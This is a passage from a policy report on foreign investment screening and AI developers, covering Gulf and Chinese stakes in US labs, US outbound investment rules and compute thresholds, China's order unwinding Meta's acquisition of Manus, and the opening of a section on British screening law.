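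In February 2026, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about these allegations. They asked whether Chinese investors owned part of SpaceX and whether the Pentagon had considered this under the FOCI rules. US law does not forbid Chinese investors from owning shares in a defense contractor, and a small passive stake would not give them access to secrets. But officials cannot confirm that a stake is small and passive without knowing who owns it. Investors who hide behind several layers of companies are also more worrying than those who file openly, since a fund that wants only a return has less reason to conceal itself.

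### What a stock market listing changes

Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic or SpaceX without asking the company. SpaceX marketed its stock abroad from the start. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) registered up to 55,555,555 shares for small investors in the European Union, about a tenth of the number in the main offering. SpaceX also announced a separate offer in Britain (*Launch of UK Retail Offer*, 2026). State funds that hold shares in thousands of listed companies, such as Norway's, can buy shares in a lab the same way.

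CFIUS cannot review a foreign investor's share purchase as long as the investor stays passive and holds no more than 10% of the votes. A private lab can usually stop a shareholder from selling to a buyer it distrusts, as Anthropic's stance on the sale of FTX's stake showed. A listed lab has much less power to block sales of its ordinary shares.

Going public also gives a lab some protection. Under US securities law, an investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares has to disclose it. A listed company also generally cannot give important news to selected shareholders before everyone else unless they agree to keep it confidential, which makes private briefings for a favored foreign fund legally riskier for the lab. At Anthropic's offer price, 5% of the Class A shares would cost tens of billions of dollars, but smaller stakes often become public too, because investment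 managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares generally have to report their holdings every quarter. State funds such as Saudi Arabia's and Norway's file these reports.

Listing also gives a lab far more sources of money. Before the banks took up extra shares, Anthropic had raised about $107 billion from its public offering and the private sale. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. With that much demand, the company could have turned away any single state fund.

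A public listing hardly changes who controls a lab. Founders of technology companies have become used to keeping control afterwards, and 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A hostile foreign bidder that tried to replace the directors of Anthropic or SpaceX, as Broadcom did at Qualcomm, would fail unless it persuaded the holders of the special shares.

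Directors of a public benefit corporation can also turn down a high price more easily than directors of an ordinary company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's high offer for the company merely because they thought he was the wrong owner. By contrast, Anthropic's board could weigh the public interest before a foreign bid reached CFIUS. Some shareholders dislike this arrangement because it gives the board more power at their expense.

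### The US government as a shareholder

The US government could also buy a stake in a lab. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A stake on those terms would give the government part of a lab's profits but little say in its decisions. A golden share like the one in US Steel would let the government veto certain decisions without giving it a share of the profits.

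OpenAI proposed a broader version in an April 2026 policy paper. Its public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI did not specify how much the labs would contribute, which is the hardest part to agree on. Anthropic took a smaller step on its own, putting 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that it set up. The transfer is therefore corporate philanthropy and gives the government no ownership.

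CFIUS would not review a purchase by the US government, because the buyer would not be foreign, but the purchase could still complicate screening. If the government owned part of a lab, it would profit when the lab's shares rose, and might be reluctant to block a foreign investor willing to pay a high price. It could also use reviews to keep foreign money out of competing labs. To limit the conflict, the government could give its shares to a body with no role in CFIUS and make them non-voting.

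### Does Gulf money bring influence?

The argument that Gulf money is harmless rests on the voting rules. MGX cannot choose directors at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, and it would gain little by antagonizing the people who can. It has made a great deal of money without interfering. When it invested in Anthropic's $65 billion round, it said the money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" as well as computing capacity. Because MGX backs three rivals, it also has less reason to sabotage one of them, although it would have more reason to pass information between them if it ever received any.

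Money from passive investors also has benefits. A lab that raises $30 billion in one round can build more computing capacity and, if its managers choose, spend more on safety research. If the investors receive only shares, the public gets those benefits without much security risk.

Critics object that votes are only one way to influence a company. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, yet Anthropic depends on them for much of its business. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic told investors that these partners might put their own computing needs first and might learn things that help them compete.

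Future Shock adds that suppliers' contracts give them rights over matters such as when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, but cautions that having these rights does not prove a supplier has used them to pressure the company. The same caution applies to MGX, but Amazon and Google show how a shareholder without votes could matter a great deal if it also supplied computing power.

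Some Gulf state investors in US labs are also becoming their data center suppliers. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, a US operator, and MGX and SoftBank were among the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. G42, one of MGX's founding partners, agreed in 2025 to build a large site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use. Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia a few months before Humain bought shares in xAI. CFIUS held up Cerebras's listing over a similar dual role, because G42 was both an investor in the company and its main customer.

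A state's leverage over a lab depends on how quickly the lab could replace what the state provides. Money is fairly easy to replace while investors are enthusiastic. In October, before its listing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, and it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales. But its long-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion. If its revenue disappointed and markets fell, it might need money from state funds much more than it does now, and those funds could then ask for terms they would not have raised in 2026.

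A data center is harder to replace, because a new one needs land, power and chips that may take years to assemble. A host government could delay permits, cut the electricity or demand access to the building. If the lab stored model weights there, the government would also be physically close to them. The United States has leverage through export licenses for chips, as it did over Microsoft's deal with G42. A Gulf state that abused its position might lose its supply of new hardware, which should deter it except in a serious dispute.

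MGX's stake in Anthropic also raises a moral objection, because the fund's profits enrich Abu Dhabi's rulers even if it never asks Anthropic for anything. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points out that Anthropic's May policy paper argued that democracies must lead in AI without mentioning that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of the company. Investment screening is not suited to this problem, because a friendly government's profits do not threaten US national security.

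The evidence so far mostly supports the view that foreign shareholders in the labs are passive, but that view understates the concerns about data centers. CFIUS can examine a foreign investor's other business with a lab when it has a deal to review. If the shares are passive and the data center is abroad, CFIUS may have no deal to review, and the terms of the computing contract and the export license will then matter more than the size of the stake.

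## US limits on funding AI developers in China and other rival states

US outbound investment rules forbid Americans to make some investments in Chinese AI developers and require them to report others to the Treasury. Officials do not review each deal as CFIUS does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. Investors must decide for themselves whether the rules ban a deal, and the Treasury can fine them later if they are wrong.

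### Why restrict outgoing money?

US investment limits can deny Chinese labs more than money, which they can also raise at home. The U.S. Treasury stated in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) that US investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone". An American investor may also bring management advice, contacts with other investors and skilled staff, access to foreign markets, and a reputation that makes the next round of funding easier. For a young lab, having a famous Silicon Valley fund as a shareholder could help persuade a researcher to join or a foreign customer to sign.

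The US government's concern is mainly military. China's government can direct companies to acquire technology and compel them to share it with the armed forces and intelligence services. US officials fear that these companies will learn from their American investors, which is the reverse of the concern when CFIUS examines a foreign investor's access to a US company.

### From executive order to statute

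President Biden began the program with an executive order on August 9, 2023. He declared a national emergency and named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern. The order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury then consulted twice on the details, and many companies asked for clear definitions and a narrow scope. The Treasury published the final rules in November 2024, and they took effect on January 2, 2025.

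In December 2025, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act added the program to the Defense Production Act, which also gives CFIUS its powers, so the program no longer depends on the President renewing an emergency declaration each year. The act also extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to supercomputing and hypersonic systems.

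On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the act. Comments close on December 7, 2026, and the act requires final rules by March 13, 2027. Until then the 2025 rules stay in force, and the new ones will not apply to earlier deals, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### Which AI developers the current rules cover

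The current rules apply to a Chinese company that develops certain AI systems. Under the Treasury's definitions, a company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, legal home or principal place of business in China, or if Chinese people or entities hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. "Develop" includes substantially modifying someone else's model. A company that only adapts a model for its own internal, non-commercial use generally falls outside the rules, unless the use is sensitive, such as surveillance.

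What the system does, how much computation went into training it and who built it then decide how the rules treat the investment.

| | The rules ban the investment | The investor must report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training computation** | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |
| **Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use** | The system is designed only for such a use, or the developer intends one | The system is designed for such a use, but does not meet the test for a ban |
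| **Other uses** | None | The developer intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |
| **Restricted lists** | The developer is on certain US lists and does anything in this table | None |

The computation figures count the additions, multiplications and similar steps that the hardware performs during training. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the general threshold of 10^25 for a ban. Doubling either the parameters or the data would put it well over. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to reach 10^25 but only seven hours to reach the reporting threshold of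 10^23. The reporting threshold therefore covers many models far from the frontier.

The threshold for a ban is also ten times lower than the 10^26 operations in the Biden administration's export control on model weights. An American fund could therefore be barred from investing in a Chinese lab even if an American lab could export models trained with the same amount of compute without a license under that control.

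Training computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because a lab with a more efficient training method can build a stronger model while staying below the threshold. Outsiders may also struggle to learn how much computation a lab used, because labs do not always publish it. The rules hold investors responsible for what they had reason to know as well as what they knew, so a fund cannot avoid responsibility by not asking.

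The test for military and surveillance uses has a different problem, which is that it depends on the lab's intentions, and a lab that wants American investment has an incentive to describe those as civilian. Suppose a lab designs image recognition software that both shops and intelligence services could use. If the lab intends to sell it to intelligence services, the rules ban the investment. If the lab designed it partly for intelligence work but does not intend to pursue that use, the investor only has to file a report.

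### What the October 2026 proposal would change

Treasury's proposal would ban investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, regardless of the system's purpose or size. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls this significantly more restrictive than the current test. The proposal's term "super intelligence systems" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the ban would not be limited to unusually capable models.

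Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury dropped the computation thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. Rhodium reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The current definition is broad too, but its tests for use and computation limit its effect. Without those tests, a Shanghai start-up that sells a tutoring app could fall under the same ban as China's leading labs.

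Congress did not require a flat ban. The COINS Act lets the Treasury set the technical parameters for each sector, according to the department's press release, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). A flat ban is easier to apply, since investors would no longer need to find out how much computing power a lab used to train its model, which the lab may keep secret. But it would also stop investments with little military relevance, and it would end most of the reports from which the Treasury now learns which smaller Chinese AI companies Americans are funding.

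The proposal would also count more companies as Chinese. A company would qualify if a Chinese person can direct its management by contract or other means, even if that person owns less than half of it. "Principal place of business" would include the place where a company does most of its work, even if its official headquarters are elsewhere.

The proposed rules would apply only to investments above $50,000, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The current rules have no such minimum for buying shares directly. The exception might help an individual who backs a friend's start-up, but it wouldn't help a venture fund buying a meaningful stake in a lab.

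### Listed shares, funds and joint ventures

The largest exception is for publicly traded shares. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, Americans may buy them on an exchange in any country, as long as they get no more than standard minority shareholder protections. The October proposal would keep this exception. President Trump had considered restricting such purchases in his February 2025 investment policy, along with investments by pension funds and university endowments, according to the law firm McDermott.

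The exception fits the Treasury's theory fairly well when one shareholder sells to another, because the lab gets no new money or advice, but less well when a listed company issues new shares. Banks were unsure whether the exception covered routine public offerings, so the Treasury updated its guidance in late 2025. *Updated FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) reports that follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells more shares, are exempt. A listed Chinese lab can therefore raise new money from Americans who get no special rights.

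The rules can cover an American's stake as a limited partner in a foreign fund if the investor knows the fund is likely to invest in Chinese AI companies and the fund later makes an investment that the rules would restrict for an American. The stake is exempt if the investor commits no more than $2 million or gets a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for such deals.

The rules cover joint ventures wherever the partners set them up. They would ban an American company from forming a company in Dubai with a Chinese lab to train a model above the threshold. They also cover an American company that builds a new AI business in China, with an exception for supporting a subsidiary's work that began before 2025. As with CFIUS, an ordinary loan is exempt, but one that carries a share of profits or the right to appoint a director is not.

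### Duties of Americans who work for foreign funds

The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents even when they work abroad. A green card holder is a US person under these rules, though the same person is a foreign person when investing in a US lab.

An American director or senior executive of a foreign fund may not direct or approve a deal that the rules would ban for an American investor. Suppose an American is one of five partners on the investment committee of a London fund that wants to buy into a Chinese lab. The fund can go ahead if no American company or person controls it, but the American partner may not make a recommendation, take part in the vote, review or sign the documents, or negotiate with the lab.

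An American executive who directs a reportable deal at an independent foreign fund currently has no personal duty to report it, but the proposal would create one. Rhodium expects this to complicate recusals and thinks companies may come to see American staff as liabilities. The new duty may matter little for AI deals, because the proposal would ban nearly all of them, but chip deals would often remain reportable.

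American parent companies must take all reasonable steps to stop their foreign subsidiaries from making banned investments, and must report the subsidiaries' other covered deals. The Treasury's first penalty under these rules was for a subsidiary's unreported deal. In July 2026 it fined a US company, Amidi, $200,000, and it announced the fine in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). Amidi had not reported that its subsidiary put about $92,500 into a Chinese AI and robotics company. The fine was more than twice the investment, which would have been legal if Amidi had filed a form within 30 days of completion.

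### A US fund is offered 5% of a Chinese lab

Suppose a US venture fund can buy 5% of a Beijing lab for $100 million. The lab makes a commercial chatbot and used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model.

If the fund buys the shares directly from the lab, the current rules ban the deal. They have no minimum percentage, so even a small stake is covered, and giving up voting rights does not change that. The fund could ask the Treasury for a national interest exemption. If it invested without one, it could face a civil fine of up to $200 million, twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could force it to sell. Deliberate violations can also bring prison sentences. If the lab's largest model had been trained with only 5 × 10^24 operations, the fund could have invested and reported the deal afterwards, provided the lab was not on a restricted list and did not intend its models for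 banned uses. The October proposal would ban the investment in either case.

If the lab's founders create a holding company in Singapore and the fund buys 5% of that instead, the result is usually the same. The rules cover a company of any nationality that holds shares in a covered Chinese company, if the Chinese company accounts for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending. A holding company that does little except own the Beijing lab would meet this test.

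The current rules might not apply if the lab's managers and researchers moved to Singapore, its Beijing office closed, and Chinese citizens held only 30% of its shares and a minority of its board seats. The proposal might still cover the company if a Chinese founder could direct its management, even if that founder had lived in Singapore for years. Rhodium thinks the Treasury wants to avoid the difficulty it had justifying a review of the US firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, which had moved to Singapore.

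Finally, suppose the lab lists its shares in Hong Kong and the fund buys 5% on the exchange. The current rules allow this under an exception for listed shares, even though Hong Kong counts as part of China and the lab's model is above the threshold. If the lab also gave the fund a board seat, the exception would not apply and the purchase would be illegal. A fund that orders shares in the initial offering should check the Treasury's guidance first, because the shares are not yet trading. The fund also needs to check US sanctions, which separately forbid Americans to buy listed shares in certain Chinese companies linked to the military.

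### Do the limits slow Chinese AI?

The rules may have little effect because Chinese AI developers have other sources of money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI research from their existing businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Chinese state funds and investors from Europe or the Gulf can also invest. Rhodium reports that the Treasury is concerned about US drug companies losing access to Chinese innovation while European rivals remain free to invest. The same could happen in AI. Rhodium expects Washington to press trading partners to adopt similar controls.

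Supporters reply that investors are not interchangeable. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted in an Associated Press story, said that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". He also thinks the proposal signals to markets that Washington is watching where American money goes. The argument that investors differ is more convincing for a start-up whose founders have no contacts abroad than for ByteDance, which can already recruit internationally and does not need a venture fund's introductions.

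There is little public evidence of how the limits have affected American investment in Chinese AI companies. In the program's first 21 months, the Treasury received about 100 reports of investments in Chinese chip and AI companies, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The reports came from venture firms, asset managers, banks, entrepreneurs and other individuals, so some Americans have continued to invest. But the Treasury gave no dollar total and did not separate AI from chips. The count also leaves out exempt purchases of listed shares, deals that investors failed to report, and deals they abandoned because of the ban.

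There is also no comparable count from before 2025, because investors had no duty to report then. Even a clear fall in American investment since 2023 would not prove that the rules caused it. In June 2023, two months before Biden signed his order, Sequoia Capital, one of the largest US venture firms, announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm. Political pressure and fear of future rules had probably begun to change investors' behavior by then, and Beijing's restrictions on technology companies gave them another reason to leave.

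A better test would compare Chinese AI start-ups that lost American backers with similar ones that never had any. If the first group found new funding but hired fewer experienced researchers or won fewer foreign customers, that would support the Treasury's view that American investors' contacts matter more than their money. If both groups did equally well, the rules would mostly cost American investors returns. Either way, the ban would do little to slow labs that never needed foreign investors.

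## How China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus

On April 27, 2026, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI agent developer it had bought four months earlier. Meta is American and Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, so neither was formally a Chinese company. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had used its 2021 investment screening measures to undo a completed deal.

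### China's security review measures

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, and the Ministry of Commerce jointly lead the reviews through an office at the NDRC. Under the rules as published in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, foreign investors must file before investing in defense industries or near military sites, whatever the size of the stake. They must also file before gaining "actual control" of a company in other sectors that matter to national security, including energy, infrastructure, finance, "key technologies" and important information technology and internet services. O'Melveny reads these broad phrases as covering AI, which the list does not name.

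Investors have actual control if they own more than half of a company, or if their votes let them significantly influence its board or shareholders' meetings. Significant influence over its business decisions, staff, finances or technology also counts, however the investor gets it. Another translation of the NDRC and Ministry of Commerce's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) gives the ownership threshold as "not less than 50%". The difference would matter for a 50-50 joint venture, although the influence tests would probably cover it anyway.

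The measures apply to investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", but do not define "indirectly". A simple example would be a foreign company buying a Cayman Islands firm that owns a business in Beijing, but the Manus order went further than that.

The office has 15 working days to decide whether a deal needs a review and 30 more for a general review. If it still has concerns, it opens a special review of 60 working days, which it can extend. It can then clear the deal, clear it on conditions that the parties accept in writing, or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, they must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the previous situation. Government bodies, companies and members of the public can all suggest that the office review a deal.

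Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) makes the decision final, so the parties' best chance to influence it is before the office decides. According to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, companies often sound out officials while they are still designing a deal, then restructure or drop it if the risk looks too high. As in the United States, the few public prohibitions therefore understate how much the reviews affect investment.

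| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can block a deal** | The review office | Only the President |
| **New operations** | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| **Small stakes with technical access** | Outside defense, investors must file only if they gain actual control | CFIUS can review them in a TID US business |
| **Normal time limit** | 105 working days (about five months), or longer with an extension | 105 calendar days, or 120 with an extension |
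| **Reasons** | The measures do not require officials to give any | Owners can demand the unclassified reasons |
| **Courts** | No appeal | Owners can bring due process claims |

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Most dates in the Manus case come from official notices or the companies' statements. The purchase price, the travel restrictions and the terms of the later buyback come from press reports. Explanations of the government's reasons are inferences.

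Manus grew out of Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company established in April 2022. The company's engineers developed the early version of the agent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by a Chinese disputes lawyer in an analysis on the legal site Chambers. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte., was set up around 2023 and became the agent's official developer. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. Media reports also mention a Cayman Islands holding company, which public records do not confirm.

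Manus launched in March 2025 and attracted attention because it could do long tasks, such as research and coding, with little human help. That spring Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million funding round, and one of the firm's partners joined Manus's board. Over the summer the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. By December it reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

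Manus announced on December 29, 2025 that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would keep a stake and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

### The inquiry and the one-sentence order

On January 8, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. It never published a finding that the companies had broken any of them.

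In late March, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. As the Chambers analysis points out, the Journal described this as guidance and not a formal exit ban, although some accounts call it a travel ban. The distinction might have made little practical difference to an executive in Beijing, since ignoring the advice could have led to a formal ban. On April 2, the Ministry of Commerce said it was not aware of the matter.

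In a one-sentence order on April 27, the review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta, which replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

O'Melveny explains why regulators probably chose investment screening over the other tools they had considered. Export controls and data rules would not have let them reverse a change of ownership. A competition review could have, but it would have taken longer and required the regulator to have evidence of harm to competition and publish a reasoned decision.

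Export controls were also a poor fit for Manus. The closest entry on China's control list at the time covered technologies such as speech recognition and AI interfaces, but only those designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Nothing public shows that Manus's agent met that description.

### How Chinese jurisdiction reached a Singapore company

Officials referred to a "project" rather than a company, which avoided the question of where Manus was legally based. According to the Chambers analysis, they likely reasoned that the project had a territorial connection to China because engineers there had started the work. The product, the technology and much of the team then continued in Singapore, so officials could treat the move and the sale as one continuous process. On this view, Meta's purchase was an indirect foreign investment in a project that began in China, because it gave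 a foreign company control of the result.

This reasoning has a gap. The measures cover investments within China and refer to control of "the invested enterprise", but if Manus had already moved its business abroad, it is unclear which Chinese enterprise Meta gained control of. The Beijing company may still have existed, but no public record shows that Meta bought it. The lawyer's analysis acknowledges that the order does not identify the legal link between the project's Chinese origins and the foreign investment rules. A court might have required an explanation, but the parties could not challenge the decision in court.

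The order also leaves open how strong a company's connections to China must be for China to claim jurisdiction. O'Melveny advises clients to assume that any AI business with Chinese origins may fall within China's reach, wherever it is now headquartered. The Chambers analysis is narrower, because it bases jurisdiction on work done in China and not on the founders' nationality. On that reading, a Chinese citizen who starts a lab in San Francisco with no earlier Chinese business should be safe from a Chinese order, but a lab that spent its first year in Beijing might not be, even if it has since replaced all of its original code.

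If the US Treasury adopts its October proposal, a lab that moves to Singapore under a Chinese founder could be barred by the US from taking American venture money and by China from selling itself to an American buyer.

It is less clear how China could have forced Meta to comply. The measures provide for negative entries in a credit system but not for fines, and Chinese officials had no direct power over share registers in Singapore. But they had power over people and businesses in China, and the reported travel guidance suggests that they were willing to use it. Neither Meta nor Manus has said publicly how much that power influenced their decisions.

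### Separating the two companies

Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by the time of the order, according to O'Melveny. It barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems only at the start of June, about a month after the order, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta also told its own staff to phase out Manus.

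Manus confirmed the separation on August 11. It told users it would delete data some of them had created since December 29, the day Meta bought the company, and gave them until August 23 to back it up. It attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", without saying which ones, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). A cut-off date is a practical way to divide records, but deleting them does not remove what employees learned from them or undo the training of any model that used them.

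Code raises a similar problem, because engineers can reuse an idea without copying a file. The risk is particularly high for Manus. According to Geopolitechs, observers argued from the start over how much of its agent was original and how much was a clever way of connecting other companies' models and tools. An engineer who had studied such software for several months could probably rebuild parts of it from memory.

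Deutscher (2026) noted in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* that after the deal collapsed, Meta put more effort into its own agents and released one called Muse. She does not suggest that Muse contains anything from Manus. To check, Chinese officials would have needed access to Meta's code and a way to tell independent work from borrowed ideas. A frontier lab would be even harder to separate from its buyer if its model weights had been copied.

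The shares were easier to return. In June, early investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the founding team was running the company independently again by early September.

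In October, Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million in its first funding round since the founders and investors bought it back, according to *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (Stenlund, 2026). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, according to *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (AsiaOne, 2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Benchmark was not among the investors named. Manus had reportedly considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, but it will not begin the listing process before 2027.

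### New limits on other Chinese labs

According to Geopolitechs, Bloomberg reported three days before the Manus order that China was considering requiring leading AI start-ups to get government approval before accepting American investment.

The evidence of pressure on offshore ownership is firmer. Many Chinese technology companies have used a "red-chip" structure, in which a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, takes foreign money and controls the business in China through shares or contracts. *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li, 2026) reports that closer scrutiny of foreign capital is forcing more companies to dismantle these structures. The Manus case cannot be the only cause, because DIGITIMES, which published the article, had already reported in March that China was curbing red-chip listings to stem capital outflows.

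Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, is the clearest example. The Wall Street Journal reported on November 13 that it planned to close its Cayman holding company, buy back early investors' shares and have them reinvest the money in its main company in China, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology outlet. The commentary adds that investors may still be able to deal in dollars through an entity outside mainland China. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* also links the restructuring to new action by Chinese regulators.

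Moonshot is therefore still open to foreign money. It was considering a $5 billion Hong Kong listing involving Western banks, according to *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026). Once the shares trade, the US exception for listed securities could let Americans buy them. The main change is that early foreign investors would hold their stakes in a company inside China, where regulators could review a sale without relying on the word "indirectly" in their rules.

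DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so limits on foreign capital matter less to it than new controls on technology exports. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026). The draft would ban exports of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents meant for critical settings such as defense. It could also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters. If the final rules cover general-purpose agents, they would close the gap that made export controls hard to apply to Manus.

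An account affiliated with Chinese state television said on October 22 that the labs DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). It also said the proposed controls would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites and apps. Earlier in the year, officials had discussed a stricter idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which was to limit overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

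China has also tightened its rules on overseas investment. Officials can now review transfers of capital and technology abroad on security grounds, and the rules extend to sending technical experts overseas or running training programs there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). A start-up that wanted to copy Manus's move to Singapore might therefore need approval to relocate its engineers, even before it had a buyer. These rules apply to what companies transfer, and Chinese authorities have not publicly confirmed travel limits on the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot or other labs.

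### Arguments for and against the order

Officials gave no reasons for the order, so the arguments for it come mostly from others. The Chambers analysis presents it partly as protection for China's AI industry. Start-ups in China benefit from plentiful data, relatively inexpensive engineers and cheap electricity. If founders use these advantages to build a business and then sell it to an American technology company, China loses it just as it becomes valuable. The buyer might also want to eliminate a future competitor.

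This argument supports industrial policy better than it supports a national security order, because it would apply equally to a successful games company. To justify the order on security grounds, officials would have to explain what Meta could do with Manus that would harm China, and they have not. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China regards AI talent and capabilities as a core national security asset. He also thought the order mirrored US export controls and investment curbs.

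Supporters can also point out that other governments have taken similar action against foreign deals. The United States used a review of a completed purchase to force changes at TikTok, although TikTok's American users and business gave it a clearer connection to the United States than Manus had to China. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its expected effects on European markets, but the Commission applied published revenue thresholds and the companies could challenge its reasoning in court.

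Critics of the Chinese system mainly object that officials have too much discretion. An investor who doesn't know why officials blocked one deal can't design the next to avoid the same problem. O'Melveny expects the order to discourage foreign purchases of AI companies with Chinese origins, and suggests that some buyers may want to approach the NDRC before closing a deal. That would reduce the risk of a forced sale, but it would also give the government a say over companies that had tried to leave China.

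Manus's recovery offers some evidence for each side. Its reported valuation in October was $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid, so losing an American owner did not ruin it. But its annualized revenue had reportedly grown from about $100 million to $500 million by June, so the new investors paid about eight times annual revenue, while Meta had paid at least 20 times. Doubts about future growth or the messy separation could explain much of the lower multiple, but investors may also have paid less because they could no longer count on selling Manus to a foreign technology company.

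If investors in other Chinese start-ups make the same calculation, raising money will become more expensive for founders. Those who expect to need foreign capital may then leave China before they write any code, when there is no project for regulators to claim.

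## Screening laws in Britain, the European Union and other US allies

An American fund that buys shares in an AI lab in Paris, Toronto or Tokyo counts as a foreign investor, while in London it faces the same screening law as a British buyer. The United States exempts some British and Canadian investors from review of small stakes, but neither Britain nor Canada exempts Americans from its national security reviews.

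### Which purchases British law covers

Britain's National Security and Investment Act came into force in January 2022. It applies to UK and foreign investors alike and has no minimum deal value, according to the law firm Katten's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. A buyer needs the government's approval before completing certain purchases of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, one of which is AI. The duty applies each time the buyer's shares or votes pass one of three levels:

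- more than 25%, which in a typical British company is enough to block special resolutions, such as a change to the company's constitution
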